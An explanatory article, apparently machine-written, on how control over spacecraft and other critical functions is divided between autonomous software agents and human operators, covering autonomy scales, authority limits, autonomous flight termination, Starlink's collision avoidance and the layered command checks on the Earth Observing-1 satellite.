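# Partial autonomy of AI agents in spacecraft and other critical control functions

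## How control is divided between a spacecraft, its software and the ground

In partial autonomy, a software agent makes the decisions about some of a machine's functions alone, while people make or approve the decisions about the others. An agent here is software that chooses actions towards a goal instead of running a fixed list of commands. Space agencies have flown such agents since 1999, and similar arrangements exist in airliners, cars and industrial plants. The difficult cases are critical functions, whose failure can destroy the vehicle, end the mission or injure people. Battery management is critical because draining the battery can lose the spacecraft, whereas a mistake in choosing which cloud to photograph only wastes a picture.

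### Flying a spacecraft from the ground

Most spacecraft have no crew, and people operate them from a control centre. ISO 14950, an international standard adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), lists the tasks involved: keeping data and services available to users, doing routine housekeeping, recovering from problems on board, and managing the spacecraft's resources so that it delivers more and lasts longer.

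Ground teams usually control a spacecraft through a command sequence, a list of commands with a time attached to each. The team plans the sequence well ahead, working out where the spacecraft must point and how much power and free memory it will have. It sends the sequence up during a contact, a period in which the spacecraft and a ground station can exchange data. On board, the flight software (the conventional program that turns commands into hardware actions) stores the sequence and releases each command at its set time. Operators can also send real-time commands for immediate execution. During contacts, the spacecraft sends down measurements of its own state, called telemetry, which the team uses to write the next sequence.

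*MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020), which describes a planning program from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, points out that a sequence records when each command should run but not what the command is for. Some sequencing languages allow "if" statements, loops and responses to events, which helps a little. But without a record of why the telescope is being turned, the software cannot work out whether the turn still makes sense after something else has gone wrong.

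Fault protection, the part of the flight software that rejects dangerous commands and reacts to dangerous states, guards against the worst outcomes. In *Safe Agents in Space*, Tran, Chien and colleagues describe how it works on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. If a sequence would point the instruments at the sun, fault protection aborts the manoeuvre. If commands would drain power to an unsafe level, it shuts down nonessential equipment and turns the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible. The engineers concede that fault protection is not foolproof, and they did not want anyone to issue a hazardous command on the assumption that it would prevent the harm.

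Safe mode is the fallback for the individual reactions. It is a minimal state in which the spacecraft secures its power, temperature and communication and waits for the ground. *Space segment operability* (2025), the current European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) standard for uncrewed spacecraft, also requires that the spacecraft be able to stay in safe mode unaided for much longer than the ground needs to react, and that operators be able to communicate with it throughout. The ground is then responsible for recovery. A drawback of safe mode, as Troesch and colleagues note, is that the spacecraft may drop later tasks that it could have carried out safely.

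Even a conventionally flown spacecraft is partly autonomous, because its fault protection acts without human approval. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a NASA paper on future crewed vehicles by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, rejects the common assumption that existing vehicles have no autonomy. An agent moves a different kind of decision on board, because it works out for itself what to do next, whereas fault protection runs responses that engineers wrote in advance.

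### Why operators delegate

Spacecraft are rarely in contact with the ground. Tran and colleagues put the typical number of contacts for a satellite in low Earth orbit at eight a day, and some deep-space missions make contact once a week or once every several weeks. ECSS therefore requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without any contact for a set number of days. For deep-space missions, this is typically ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the sun lies close to the line between the spacecraft and Earth and disrupts the radio link. A spacecraft running a stored sequence can keep working during those days, but it cannot respond to a new volcanic eruption by taking another picture.

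Signal delay is a separate problem because it remains even during a contact. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so operators on Earth know only what state a vehicle there was in minutes earlier. Some decisions must be made too quickly even for people on board. Proud and colleagues argue that many of the choices on which a crew's survival depends must be made in a split second, and that it may be safer for a computer to make them.

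Limited telemetry is another reason to give onboard software some control. Storing, transmitting and processing data all take resources, so the ground receives only part of what the sensors measure. Software on board can read the rest at the source and select the most valuable data to send. However, Tran and colleagues list limited telemetry among the difficulties of building an agent, which must itself make decisions with incomplete information.

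Labour also limits how much the ground can control. An operator can pay a team to plan the day of a single satellite but not of each of several thousand, and every satellite still has to point in the right direction, charge its batteries, send its data and avoid other satellites.

However, spacecraft decisions have long been kept on the ground, in large part because of the limits of older hardware. According to Proud and colleagues, Apollo's computers were slow and had little memory, and the end-of-decade deadline left no time to improve them. For the Space Shuttle, onboard processing was still weak, and changing the way NASA flew would have cost too much. Neither programme based its choice on a finding that people on the ground make better decisions.

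There are better reasons than habit to be cautious about autonomy, however. Tran and colleagues write that a typical mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that, if one is lost, the planets may not line up for another attempt for years. A spacecraft also has thousands of components, many of them one of a kind, whose behaviour engineers find hard to characterise. Infrequent contact with the ground makes an agent useful, but it also means that nobody may be listening when the agent goes wrong.

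### Planners, learned controllers and language models

Engineers give a planner a model of what each activity needs and what it changes, and the planner searches for a schedule in which those needs don't conflict. In MEXEC, for example, each task consists of a command, the conditions that must hold before, during or after the task, and the changes it should cause. MEXEC keeps a timeline for every resource and state it tracks, projects the expected changes along it, and places a new task only where no condition fails.

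Suppose a picture needs a warm camera and 50 megabytes of free memory, and an earlier task will fill the memory at noon. The planner looks for a slot before noon or after the next transmission to Earth. At the scheduled time, a companion program called the executive checks these conditions again against the spacecraft's actual state. If the camera is still cold, the executive waits up to a set limit before declaring the task failed, and the planner can then look for another arrangement. Planners usually hold the upper level of control, deciding which activities happen and when, while the flight software moves the wheels and valves. Engineers can read a planner's model line by line, which helps in a safety review, but any mistake in the model carries over into the plans.

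A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. It converts sensor readings into hardware commands, such as how much torque a wheel should apply or when a thruster should fire, often many times a second. It usually handles lower-level control, such as turning the spacecraft to point in a direction someone else has chosen. Its behaviour is encoded in thousands or millions of numbers, which reviewers cannot read as a set of rules.

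Language models are trained on text and produce text, which may include commands, programs or the name of a procedure to run. Designers usually place them above the planner, where they turn requests in ordinary words into formal tasks, or beside the operator, where they interpret telemetry and propose the next step. They can respond to situations that nobody modeled in advance. However, they are slow for a control loop and may give different answers to the same question, so they are poorly suited to tasks such as keeping an antenna on target.

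These are design conventions, and nothing enforces them. A language model that can send thruster commands has low-level control, wherever its designers placed it in the diagram.

### Scales of autonomy

ECSS sorts the execution of a mission into four levels.

| Level | How the mission runs | What the spacecraft must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls normal operations in real time | Run stored commands for safety purposes |
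| E2 | The spacecraft carries out operations that the ground planned and defined | Keep a schedule of commands and release them later |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts its operations to events | Start operations, including stored procedures, when an event occurs |
| E4 | The spacecraft pursues goals | Re-plan the mission on board |

The classic timed sequence is E2, and an onboard planner such as MEXEC is E4. The important step is from E3 to E4, where the software puts together the response itself instead of detecting when to use one that people have typically written beforehand. The scale does not cover whether the software needs permission to act, so a planner that waits for the ground to approve each new plan and one that acts at once would both count as E4.

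Permission is the subject of a much older scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control remote underwater vehicles and manipulators at different degrees of automation. The ten levels associated with them run as follows, in a paraphrase of the version from Sheridan's later book that Proud and colleagues reprint:

1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
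2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and must inform the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

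Engineers often summarize these levels with three phrases. A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens without their approval, which covers levels 1 to 5. A person is *on the loop* when they watch and can intervene, as at level 6, and at level 7 if the action can still be undone. Above level 7, the person is *out of the loop*. These phrases are a rough guide at best, because writers set the boundaries in different places.

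The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of operators, like those on the loop, with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Spacecraft operators may also be out of contact with the craft when a veto would make a difference.

Proud and colleagues identified a flaw in the ten levels, which combine two separate matters in a single number. Levels 2 to 4 describe who makes a decision, while levels 5 to 9 describe how it is carried out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. One system can automate each type to a different degree. Proud and colleagues built a similar set of scales for NASA, with eight levels each for observing, orienting,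 deciding and acting. They warned that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting.

### One spacecraft at several levels

ASTERIA was a small satellite that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to measure the brightness of stars. It left the International Space Station in November 2017. After its main mission ended, engineers used it to test MEXEC in orbit. MEXEC only had to reproduce ordinary operations, which meant preparing for contacts with the ground and making observations.

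People on the ground wrote all the input, so the choice of what to do stayed at Sheridan's level 1. MEXEC scheduled tasks and checked their conditions on board, which are E4 functions. But it had only 2 megabytes of memory and could hold at most 100 tasks, while ASTERIA's sequences could run to thousands of commands. Troesch and colleagues therefore let tasks start ordinary sequences, which ran their commands at E2. When a fault occurred, fault protection could clear MEXEC's tasks and stop it. This was closest to E3 because it was a prepared response to an event.

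No single level describes ASTERIA well. E4 describes the planner's design but overstates its authority, because the engineers also had fault protection stop MEXEC if it left even one task unscheduled. The planner could in principle have found another arrangement, but it was not allowed to in this experiment. E2 fits most of the commands that reached the hardware but leaves out the planner. Sheridan's scale has a similar problem with a stored sequence. A person chose every command in it, which suggests level 1, but the flight software releases those commands hours later without further approval, which suggests level 7 or above.

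It makes sense to describe the division of control one function at a time, stating who decides, who can stop the function and how late they can do so. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes a tool that NASA created, in connection with its Crew Exploration Vehicle, to set the level of automation separately for each function.

### Where the parts meet

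Dividing control by function creates an interface wherever one party's authority ends and another's begins, and an interface can fail even when both sides work as designed. The engineers on ASTERIA found such a case when they designed the command that stops MEXEC. If fault protection shut down the planner first, the executive would still be running, and one of its remaining commands could load a new set of tasks and restart the planner. The agent would then be on when it should be off, even though fault protection and the executive had both worked correctly. A planner might also respond late to the stop command during a long calculation. The team treated both as risks to design out and test for, and they do not report that either occurred in orbit.

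An ECSS standard requires every spacecraft to have some means of avoiding or recovering from conflicts between autonomous actions and ground-scheduled commands, and between one autonomous action and another. The standard largely leaves the choice of means to each mission.

A further difficulty is that people change how they work when software shares the task. In an experiment with a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that performance dropped significantly when a person and a system generated the options together, compared with either doing it alone. When the system selected among the options, operators had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. A laboratory task differs greatly from operating a spacecraft, but the result suggests that adding a person to a competent system,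 or a system to a competent person, can make performance worse.

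## Which actions an agent may take without approval

An authority limit defines which actions an agent may take without approval, to what extent and for how long. The engineers on ASTERIA set a tight limit by having fault protection stop the planner over a single unscheduled task. That limit suited an experiment, but it would be much less suitable for a satellite on course to hit another, because stopping the agent could result in the loss of both satellites.

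### Properties of an action

The first consideration is how much the operator could lose if the action is wrong. Whether the action can be reversed matters almost as much. *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, by Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues, describes LASSO, an early design for satellites that run for long periods with little supervision. LASSO may take only actions that are reversible or have limited, well-understood consequences. It may not, for example, permanently switch to a backup reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft). Yet a later example in the paper lists switching to a backup wheel among the responses without irreversible side effects. Both can be right if the old wheel still works well enough to switch back to, but then reversibility depends on the condition of the hardware as well as on the command.

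An operator can only undo a mistake that somebody notices. If a satellite switches off the wrong heater, its temperature readings soon show the error, but a slow fuel leak after a valve command may take weeks to show. Other operators may also need to see the effect. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues argue in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that it makes no difference whether software plans a manoeuvre on board or on the ground, provided the spacecraft and the ground are in constant contact. It matters more that other operators learn of the plan in time to react.

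How soon harm would occur determines whether a person has time to respond. If a battery will run flat in two days, ground controllers can usually decide what to do. If waiting is dangerous, the case for delegation is much stronger. But waiting can also improve a decision, because predictions of a close approach generally get better as it nears. Nathan Benz, who manages a satellite coordination project at NASA, says that teams occasionally make a manoeuvre and later find that it was unnecessary. Human operators can need several days to plan a manoeuvre together, so they have to commit early, while an agent that needs only a few hours can decide later.

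### Comparing the losses

An operator can combine these properties by comparing the expected loss if the agent acts alone with the expected loss if the vehicle waits for a person:

L_alone = a × H

L_wait = d × D + (1 − d) × b × H + K

Here a is the probability that the agent takes a harmful wrong action, and b is the probability that human review fails to stop it. H is the resulting loss, which is high for irreversible actions. d is the probability that harm occurs because the answer comes too late, and D is the resulting loss. K covers the ordinary losses from waiting, such as staff time and missed observations.

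The operator should delegate if L_alone is smaller. When d is small, this means roughly that the benefit of a person's review, (a − b) × H, is less than the loss it causes, d × D + K.

The numbers below are invented. In the first case, a satellite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision if it stays on course, and a person has an even chance of answering too late, so d is 1 in 2,000. A wrong manoeuvre mostly wastes fuel and interrupts service. In the second case, a spacecraft must unfold an antenna that it can't fold up again, but waiting does no harm.

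| | Urgent collision avoidance | Antenna deployment |
|---|---|---|
| a, harmful error by the agent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| b, error that survives review | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| H, loss from the error | $200,000 | $80 million |
| d, harm because of the delay | 1 in 2,000 | 0 |
| D, loss from that harm | $100 million | none |
| K, ordinary cost of waiting | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss if the agent acts alone | $2,000 | $800,000 |
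| Expected loss if the vehicle waits | about $50,900 | $180,000 |

So the agent should make the manoeuvre without approval and leave the antenna decision to people. The antenna result is fairly robust, since the delay would have to cost another $620,000 to change it.

The collision result depends heavily on how likely the collision is. SpaceX (2026) reports that its Starlink internet satellites move when the probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. At that probability, d × D falls from $50,000 to $15. Waiting then costs about $915, less than the $2,000 for acting alone. On these numbers, urgency doesn't justify delegating a manoeuvre at Starlink's threshold. The volume of manoeuvres might justify it, because a team reviewing a thousand a day needs many more people or falls behind.

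The weak point of the formula is the estimate of *a*. An agent that completes twelve flights without an error could still have an error rate of one in five, and rare failures are the ones that destroy spacecraft. This is a good reason to prohibit some actions outright, as LASSO does, even where a calculation would favour letting the agent act.

### Forms of limit

Once the operator decides what to delegate, the limit must be one that software can enforce. The examples here are invented and concern an agent that controls where a satellite points and how it moves.

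| Form | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted commands | The agent may turn the satellite but not open the fuel valves | Harmless commands may do harm in combination |
| Numerical bound | No turn faster than one degree per second | The satellite can turn slowly towards the sun |
| Time or fuel budget | No more than 200 grams of fuel a week | The agent may spend the fuel before an emergency |
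| Orbital or geographic bound | Stay within 10 kilometres of an assigned position | The position estimate may be wrong |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 48 hours unless the ground renews it | Permission may lapse during a loss of contact |

Real systems usually combine several of these.

### Destroying a rocket

Launch operators now let software decide whether to destroy a rocket in flight, even though this is a severe and irreversible action. Rockets carry a flight termination system, which destroys them if they stray off course and endanger the public. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the trajectory and sent the command. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer had about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and a mistake could destroy a rocket needlessly.

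An automatic system compares the rocket's position, taken from redundant navigation sensors, with rules that engineers set before the flight. Removing a human officer from the decision saves 3 to 5 seconds, according to a presentation published by UNOOSA (2019), the United Nations' space office. Rockets can therefore fly within wider boundaries, because the system needs less margin for a late decision.

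Autonomous flight termination software makes a grave decision with very little discretion. It is closer to fault protection than to a planner, and its authority covers one action on one flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* dates the first use to a Falcon 9 launch on February 19, 2017. Rocket Lab, another launch company, first flew its unit in shadow mode, recording its output without acting on it. Space Connect reports that the company made four such flights, with the ground-based system still in charge, before relying on the unit.

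A limit on what flight termination software may do without approval can be acceptable on an uncrewed rocket but not on a crewed one, where a false alarm can kill the crew. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that designers of uncrewed systems mainly guard against a failure to destroy the rocket, and accept that many unrecoverable errors in the termination unit will themselves trigger destruction. For crewed flights, NASA requires that no single fault destroy the vehicle, and engineers must consider delaying the explosion so that the crew can escape.

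### Starlink's collision avoidance

Starlink's collision avoidance is probably the largest delegation of a critical function in orbit. SpaceX counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. At ten minutes per review, people would need 190 hours a day to approve them all. Older satellites averaged about 36 manoeuvres a year each, and newer ones about 46.

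Hejduk and colleagues, who include SpaceX engineers, describe the system. Each satellite must stay inside a small box that SpaceX assigns it in relation to its neighbours. About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and projects its path 48 hours ahead. If the satellite is going to leave its box, the software plans a manoeuvre and checks the new path against data on nearby objects. The ground gets these data from a US Space Force squadron that screens for close approaches every eight hours. If the risk is too high, the software tries other paths until one passes, and the satellite sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

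The part of the software that plans routine manoeuvres may change the plan only for times more than 12 hours ahead. During the next 12 hours, only the collision-avoidance part may change it. For satellites climbing to or descending from their working orbits, the cut-off is 3 hours.

SpaceX has widened this authority. The Space Review reported that in 2019 the company used automatic avoidance only in operational orbits, and controllers double-checked the decisions. Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns* gives an earlier threshold of 1 in 100,000, so satellites now maneuver when the collision risk is about 33 times smaller.

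SpaceX argues that requiring human approval could be dangerous. Its *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass another operator's satellite at about 9,000 metres. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says that avoidance might have failed if it had needed human approval. But about four hours remained, which is plenty of time for an operator on duty to approve one manoeuvre. The incident is better evidence for fast tracking than for removing human approval, though approval would be harder if dozens of such cases arrived at once.

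An agent with the authority to move a satellite also needs accurate predictions of where other objects will be. SpaceX reports 22 cases in the same six months in which a satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended. It attributes 19 to late, inconsistent or inaccurate predictions of the other object's path and 3 to an outage of the website that delivers the warnings, so it blames none on a bad choice by its own software. These figures are SpaceX's own, and few other operators have to publish comparable ones.

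SpaceX also needs agreements about who moves. Under its agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA announces its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that operator typically acts well before the close approach, and SpaceX remains responsible nearer the time. The Starlink satellite then has a chance to compensate if the other operator missed its manoeuvre or only partly completed it.

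Such agreements fail when both fleets decide quickly and on their own. Hejduk and colleagues warn that each satellite may plan an escape before it learns of the other's plan, and that the two may steer into each other. Even if only one fleet is responsible for avoidance, the other may make a routine adjustment at the wrong moment. NASA and SpaceX designed an experiment to test a remedy using Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites. A shared ground service would quickly screen both fleets' plans and let one operator claim responsibility for each close approach. People with kill switches would monitor the experiment, and the team would handle any serious approach manually.

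### Mars rovers and Hivemind

The limits on a Mars rover's choice of laser targets are much easier to set, because a bad choice mostly wastes an observation. Curiosity has carried a program called AEGIS since May 2016. Scientists still specify in advance what kinds of rock interest them, but AEGIS searches the rover's camera images and points a laser instrument at the best match, a day or more before the team could choose a target. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, reports that AEGIS hit the desired material more than 93% of the time in its first four years, compared with about 24% when the team had to choose without seeing the terrain.

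With onboard navigation, people and the rover divide the driving in a similar way. People choose the destination and mark areas to avoid, and the rover finds a path around nearby rocks. The stakes are higher, since a rover that gets stuck may never move again. But unlike a satellite facing a collision, a rover can stop and wait for instructions from Earth.

The defence company Shield AI announced on August 24, 2026 that Hivemind, software it had developed to fly aircraft, had run on a satellite owned by NOVI Space (Shield AI, 2026). The satellite led a group of six, but the other five were simulated. Hivemind balanced requests for images against battery charge, pointing and the health of the spacecraft. A separate framework called SAFE, from the company Sedaro, had to approve Hivemind's commands, and the satellite carried out 189 of them in 24 hours.

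Battery charge and pointing can both be critical, so delegating them went further than delegating the choice of a rock. However, Shield AI does not say how many commands SAFE rejected. If it rejected none, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the limit would have held against a bad command. The flight was also far from routine operation because the window lasted only 24 hours.

### What rules require

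NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) give a spacecraft's crew the right to override its automation, including an automatic abort. The only exception is when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. For flight termination, NASA tells engineers to assess what people should be able to see, command and override throughout the launch. Without that assessment, a person who needs several seconds to understand an alarm might be able to stop the system from destroying a rocket that threatens a town.

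Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar procedure. The article doesn't generally require approval of each action, so an agent may act first if somebody can still intervene. The Act treats AI safety components in electricity, gas and water supply and in road traffic as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't name spacecraft.

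These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A stop button helps only if there is a safe state to stop in. A satellite usually has a safe mode, but safe mode won't move it out of the way of another satellite.

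### When small actions add up

An agent can stay within its limit on every task and still do serious damage in total. For example, if it may use up to 5% of the battery on any task without approval, ten tasks in a row could use half the battery without anyone having approved that total.

In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, estimates that the collision risk remaining after a Starlink manoeuvre is about one in a million. That is negligible for a single manoeuvre, but he expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

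That figure is probably too high for the current system. A Starlink satellite manoeuvres when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million, so the manoeuvre is unlikely to leave a larger risk. With a remaining risk of 3 in 10 million, the result is about 26%, which is still far from negligible. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, also doubts the inputs. He says that unpredictable air drag makes the collision probabilities highly inaccurate and that satellites frequently dodge threats that don't exist.

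One permitted action can also trigger another. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses tracking data to look for chains of manoeuvres within Starlink. When a satellite changes speed to avoid debris, it moves closer to a neighbour, which may then move to restore its distance and so approach the next satellite. If each response is slightly larger than the disturbance that caused it, the chain grows. In 2023, the approach of a NASA satellite led to a chain of 22 steps. A piece of debris from a Russian anti-satellite test led to 27 additional manoeuvres, and the largest number in the study was 41.

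Making each satellite respond less would stop the growth, but the gaps would shrink along the chain, so the operator would have to space the satellites further apart. Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite also take account of the neighbour behind it. In their emulation, this made the network last eight times as long. However, they inferred the chains from outside SpaceX, which has said that its layout prevents most conflicts between its own satellites.

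A cumulative budget is the natural reply to the objection. The operator limits the total fuel, number of manoeuvres or collision risk over a period, and the agent needs approval to exceed the limit. Fuel already imposes a budget of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 350 manoeuvres for a Starlink satellite, after which it must leave orbit. At 46 a year, that would last more than seven years, but the rate may not stay there. Pultarova reports 148,696 manoeuvres in the half-year before the latest one, so the half-yearly total rose by 39%. Long-term comparisons are less reliable because SpaceX has also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

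A separate manoeuvre budget for each satellite would not limit chain reactions. If one manoeuvre sets off 41 others, each on a different satellite, each of those satellites has used only one of the 350 manoeuvres in its budget. The operator therefore has to count across the whole fleet, and has to count risk as well as fuel. If SpaceX wanted no more than a 1% chance of a collision per year at the current rate of about 414,000 manoeuvres, each manoeuvre could leave a collision risk of only about 1 in 41 million.

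Once the budget runs out, a strict limit would forbid the next manoeuvre even if the satellite were about to hit something. The operator can avoid this by reserving part of the budget for emergencies and requiring approval for everything else once the rest is used up. A routine correction would then wait for the next contact, but a satellite five hours from a collision could still move without approval.

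## How an agent's commands are checked before they reach the hardware

An authority limit takes effect only when a program checks commands against it. Engineers place these programs along the command path, the chain of software and checks between an agent's decision and the hardware. One of the best-documented command paths is on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, launched in November 2000.

In 2003, engineers began flying an agent called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on the satellite. It searched new images for eruptions, floods and melting ice, and scheduled more pictures when it found any. Chien (2022) recalls in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that the demonstration was planned to last six months. But the agent became the satellite's main operations software and kept that role until 2017, although ground staff continued to maintain the orbit.

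### From an eruption to a command

*Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) gives a timeline for one case on May 7, 2004. At 13:40 Greenwich time, the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. By 14:47, onboard software had detected increased heat in the picture. The agent's planner, CASPER, took another 16 minutes to schedule a second picture, and it dropped an observation of another volcano, Stromboli, to make room. A summary reached the ground at 15:58, almost an hour after the planner had finished. The satellite photographed Erebus again at 20:10.

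A picture like this takes tens or hundreds of commands. One of them switches on Hyperion, an instrument that records 220 bands of light and can overheat if it runs for more than 19 minutes. That command has to pass through four pieces of software.

CASPER checks the whole plan, looking ahead for conflicts as MEXEC did on ASTERIA. It picks one conflict, tries a remedy such as moving or deleting an activity, and repeats until no conflicts remain. This took tens of minutes, partly because the agent could use only about 4 million processor instructions per second. CASPER also had only 32 megabytes of memory. A week of observations came to about 7,800 activities and would have needed 224 megabytes in full detail, so CASPER planned only the next several hours in detail.

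The executive, SCL, operates on a timescale of seconds. It expands each activity into commands and checks every command against the latest measurements, which arrive four times a second. Before it sends the command to switch on Hyperion, it checks that the satellite is in the right mode, that the extra load won't pull the voltage too low, and that the battery will keep a safe margin. Afterwards, it checks that the command arrived and, later, that it had the expected effect. SCL uses more detailed information about the present than CASPER does but generally doesn't model the future, so it could approve a command that leaves too little memory for a picture three hours later.

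The next stage is a software bridge that translates a specified set of the agent's messages into commands for the flight software. Its main safety function is to let operators cut the agent off. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) explain in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* that because all the agent's commands pass through the bridge, operators can easily turn the agent's control of the satellite on or off. They can also use the bridge to keep the agent in shadow mode.

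Finally, the command reaches the flight software, whose fault protection can respond within a second. The flight software cannot distinguish the agent's commands from those sent from the ground, so it applies the same checks to both, and the engineers did not have to build a second set of protections. But this also means that fault protection cannot set tighter limits for the agent than for the operators. Any tighter limits have to be enforced in the bridge or above it.

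On this path, a check allows, delays or refuses a command. Unlike the filters on some learned controllers, it does not change the command to make it safe.

### The 19-minute limit

The engineers could not test every situation the agent might meet. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, counts 38 settings that could vary from test to test. Even if each had only a normal and a failed value, covering all the combinations would take 270 billion tests, and the engineers expected to have time for about 2,400.

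They therefore asked specialists in each part of the satellite to list how the agent could damage it, and the review covered more than 80 possibilities. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard at every level, from the operators' procedures down to the flight software, and built all those that took a reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues published the results for two hazards:

| Who checks | Instrument left on too long | Instruments exposed to the sun |
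|---|---|---|
| Operators | Find the switch-off command that follows each switch-on, and verify the time between them | Verify where the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans the switch-on and switch-off together, within the maximum time | Plans turns only when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Times the instrument and switches it off if it runs too long | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
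| Fault protection | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

Suppose an error in CASPER's model leads it to schedule Hyperion to stay on for 25 minutes. An operator who reads the commands beforehand should notice that this is too long. But if CASPER makes the plan between contacts with the ground, there may be no operator to read it. SCL's timer should then switch the instrument off after 19 minutes. If the timer also fails, fault protection should act when Hyperion reaches its maximum temperature.

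Fault protection is a particularly valuable check here because it uses temperature. The operators, CASPER and SCL all count minutes, so a clock error or a wrong time limit could cause several of these checks to fail. A thermometer measures the danger more directly and would also detect an instrument that overheats after only ten minutes because of another fault.

### Three anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail. One, on January 31, 2005, arose because operators and the agent both acted on the satellite's radio. The other three show how the checks worked when they were given wrong information.

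On April 1, 2004, the agent photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copied the image into working memory. It was then supposed to run a program to sort the picture into snow, water, ice and land, and an hour later another program to look for clouds. The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code caused SCL to time out while waiting for confirmation and report a failure.

CASPER responded by deleting the cloud search, which needed the copied image. It had already committed to the first program and sent the request to SCL, so it was too late to delete that one. SCL then checked the program's prerequisites and blocked it. The engineers present this as evidence that the layers kept the agent safe, and it does show a fast check blocking a program that the planner was too slow to stop. However, the image was there all along, so the two layers cancelled work that would have succeeded.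 Running an image program without an image would also hardly have endangered the satellite.

The anomaly of July 15, 2004 began with a mistaken rule. During a contact, the satellite was due to send down its stored images and then erase them. SCL's model allowed the transceiver, the radio unit needed for this, to be switched on only if its voltage and current were at the correct level, but those readings aren't valid until the transceiver is on. SCL therefore blocked the transmission, and the operators, who were watching the contact, started it by hand. SCL also blocked the erasure because its own transmission had failed, which was a sensible precaution against losing images that nobody had received.

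Ground tests had missed the mistake because the testbed had no transceiver. Its simulator always reported readings from a unit that was already on, so the rule appeared to work. The engineers fixed the problem by removing the rule.

On February 26, 2005, after the satellite took a picture of Peru, SCL commanded it to close the cover of another instrument, the Advanced Land Imager. The cover closed, but a spike in processor load kept SCL from handling the reading in time, so SCL reported a failure and sent the command again. SCL had the highest priority of the agent's programs, but every flight software task ranked above it.

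The repeat did no harm because closing a closed cover changes nothing. But repeating a command to fire a thruster for ten seconds could give the satellite twice the push it needed. An executive that retries commands should therefore distinguish those that are safe to send twice from those that are not.

In all three cases, the checks reacted to a problem that did not exist. None of the four anomalies shows a layer stopping a command that would have damaged the satellite. The satellite's long service under the agent suggests that the arrangement was safe enough, but it isn't clear how much the checks contributed, because CASPER may have produced very few dangerous plans.

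### When layers fail together

The usual argument for layers is that a dangerous command has to get past all of them. If three layers each miss 1 dangerous command in 100, and their misses are independent, only 1 in a million gets through. The trouble is the assumption of independence. Engineers can allow for shared causes with a simple formula:

P = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)^n

Here p is the chance that one layer misses a dangerous command, n is the number of layers, and c is the share of misses whose cause defeats every layer at once. If c is 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, and the second is less than 1 in a million. The chance that every layer misses the command is then about 500 times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

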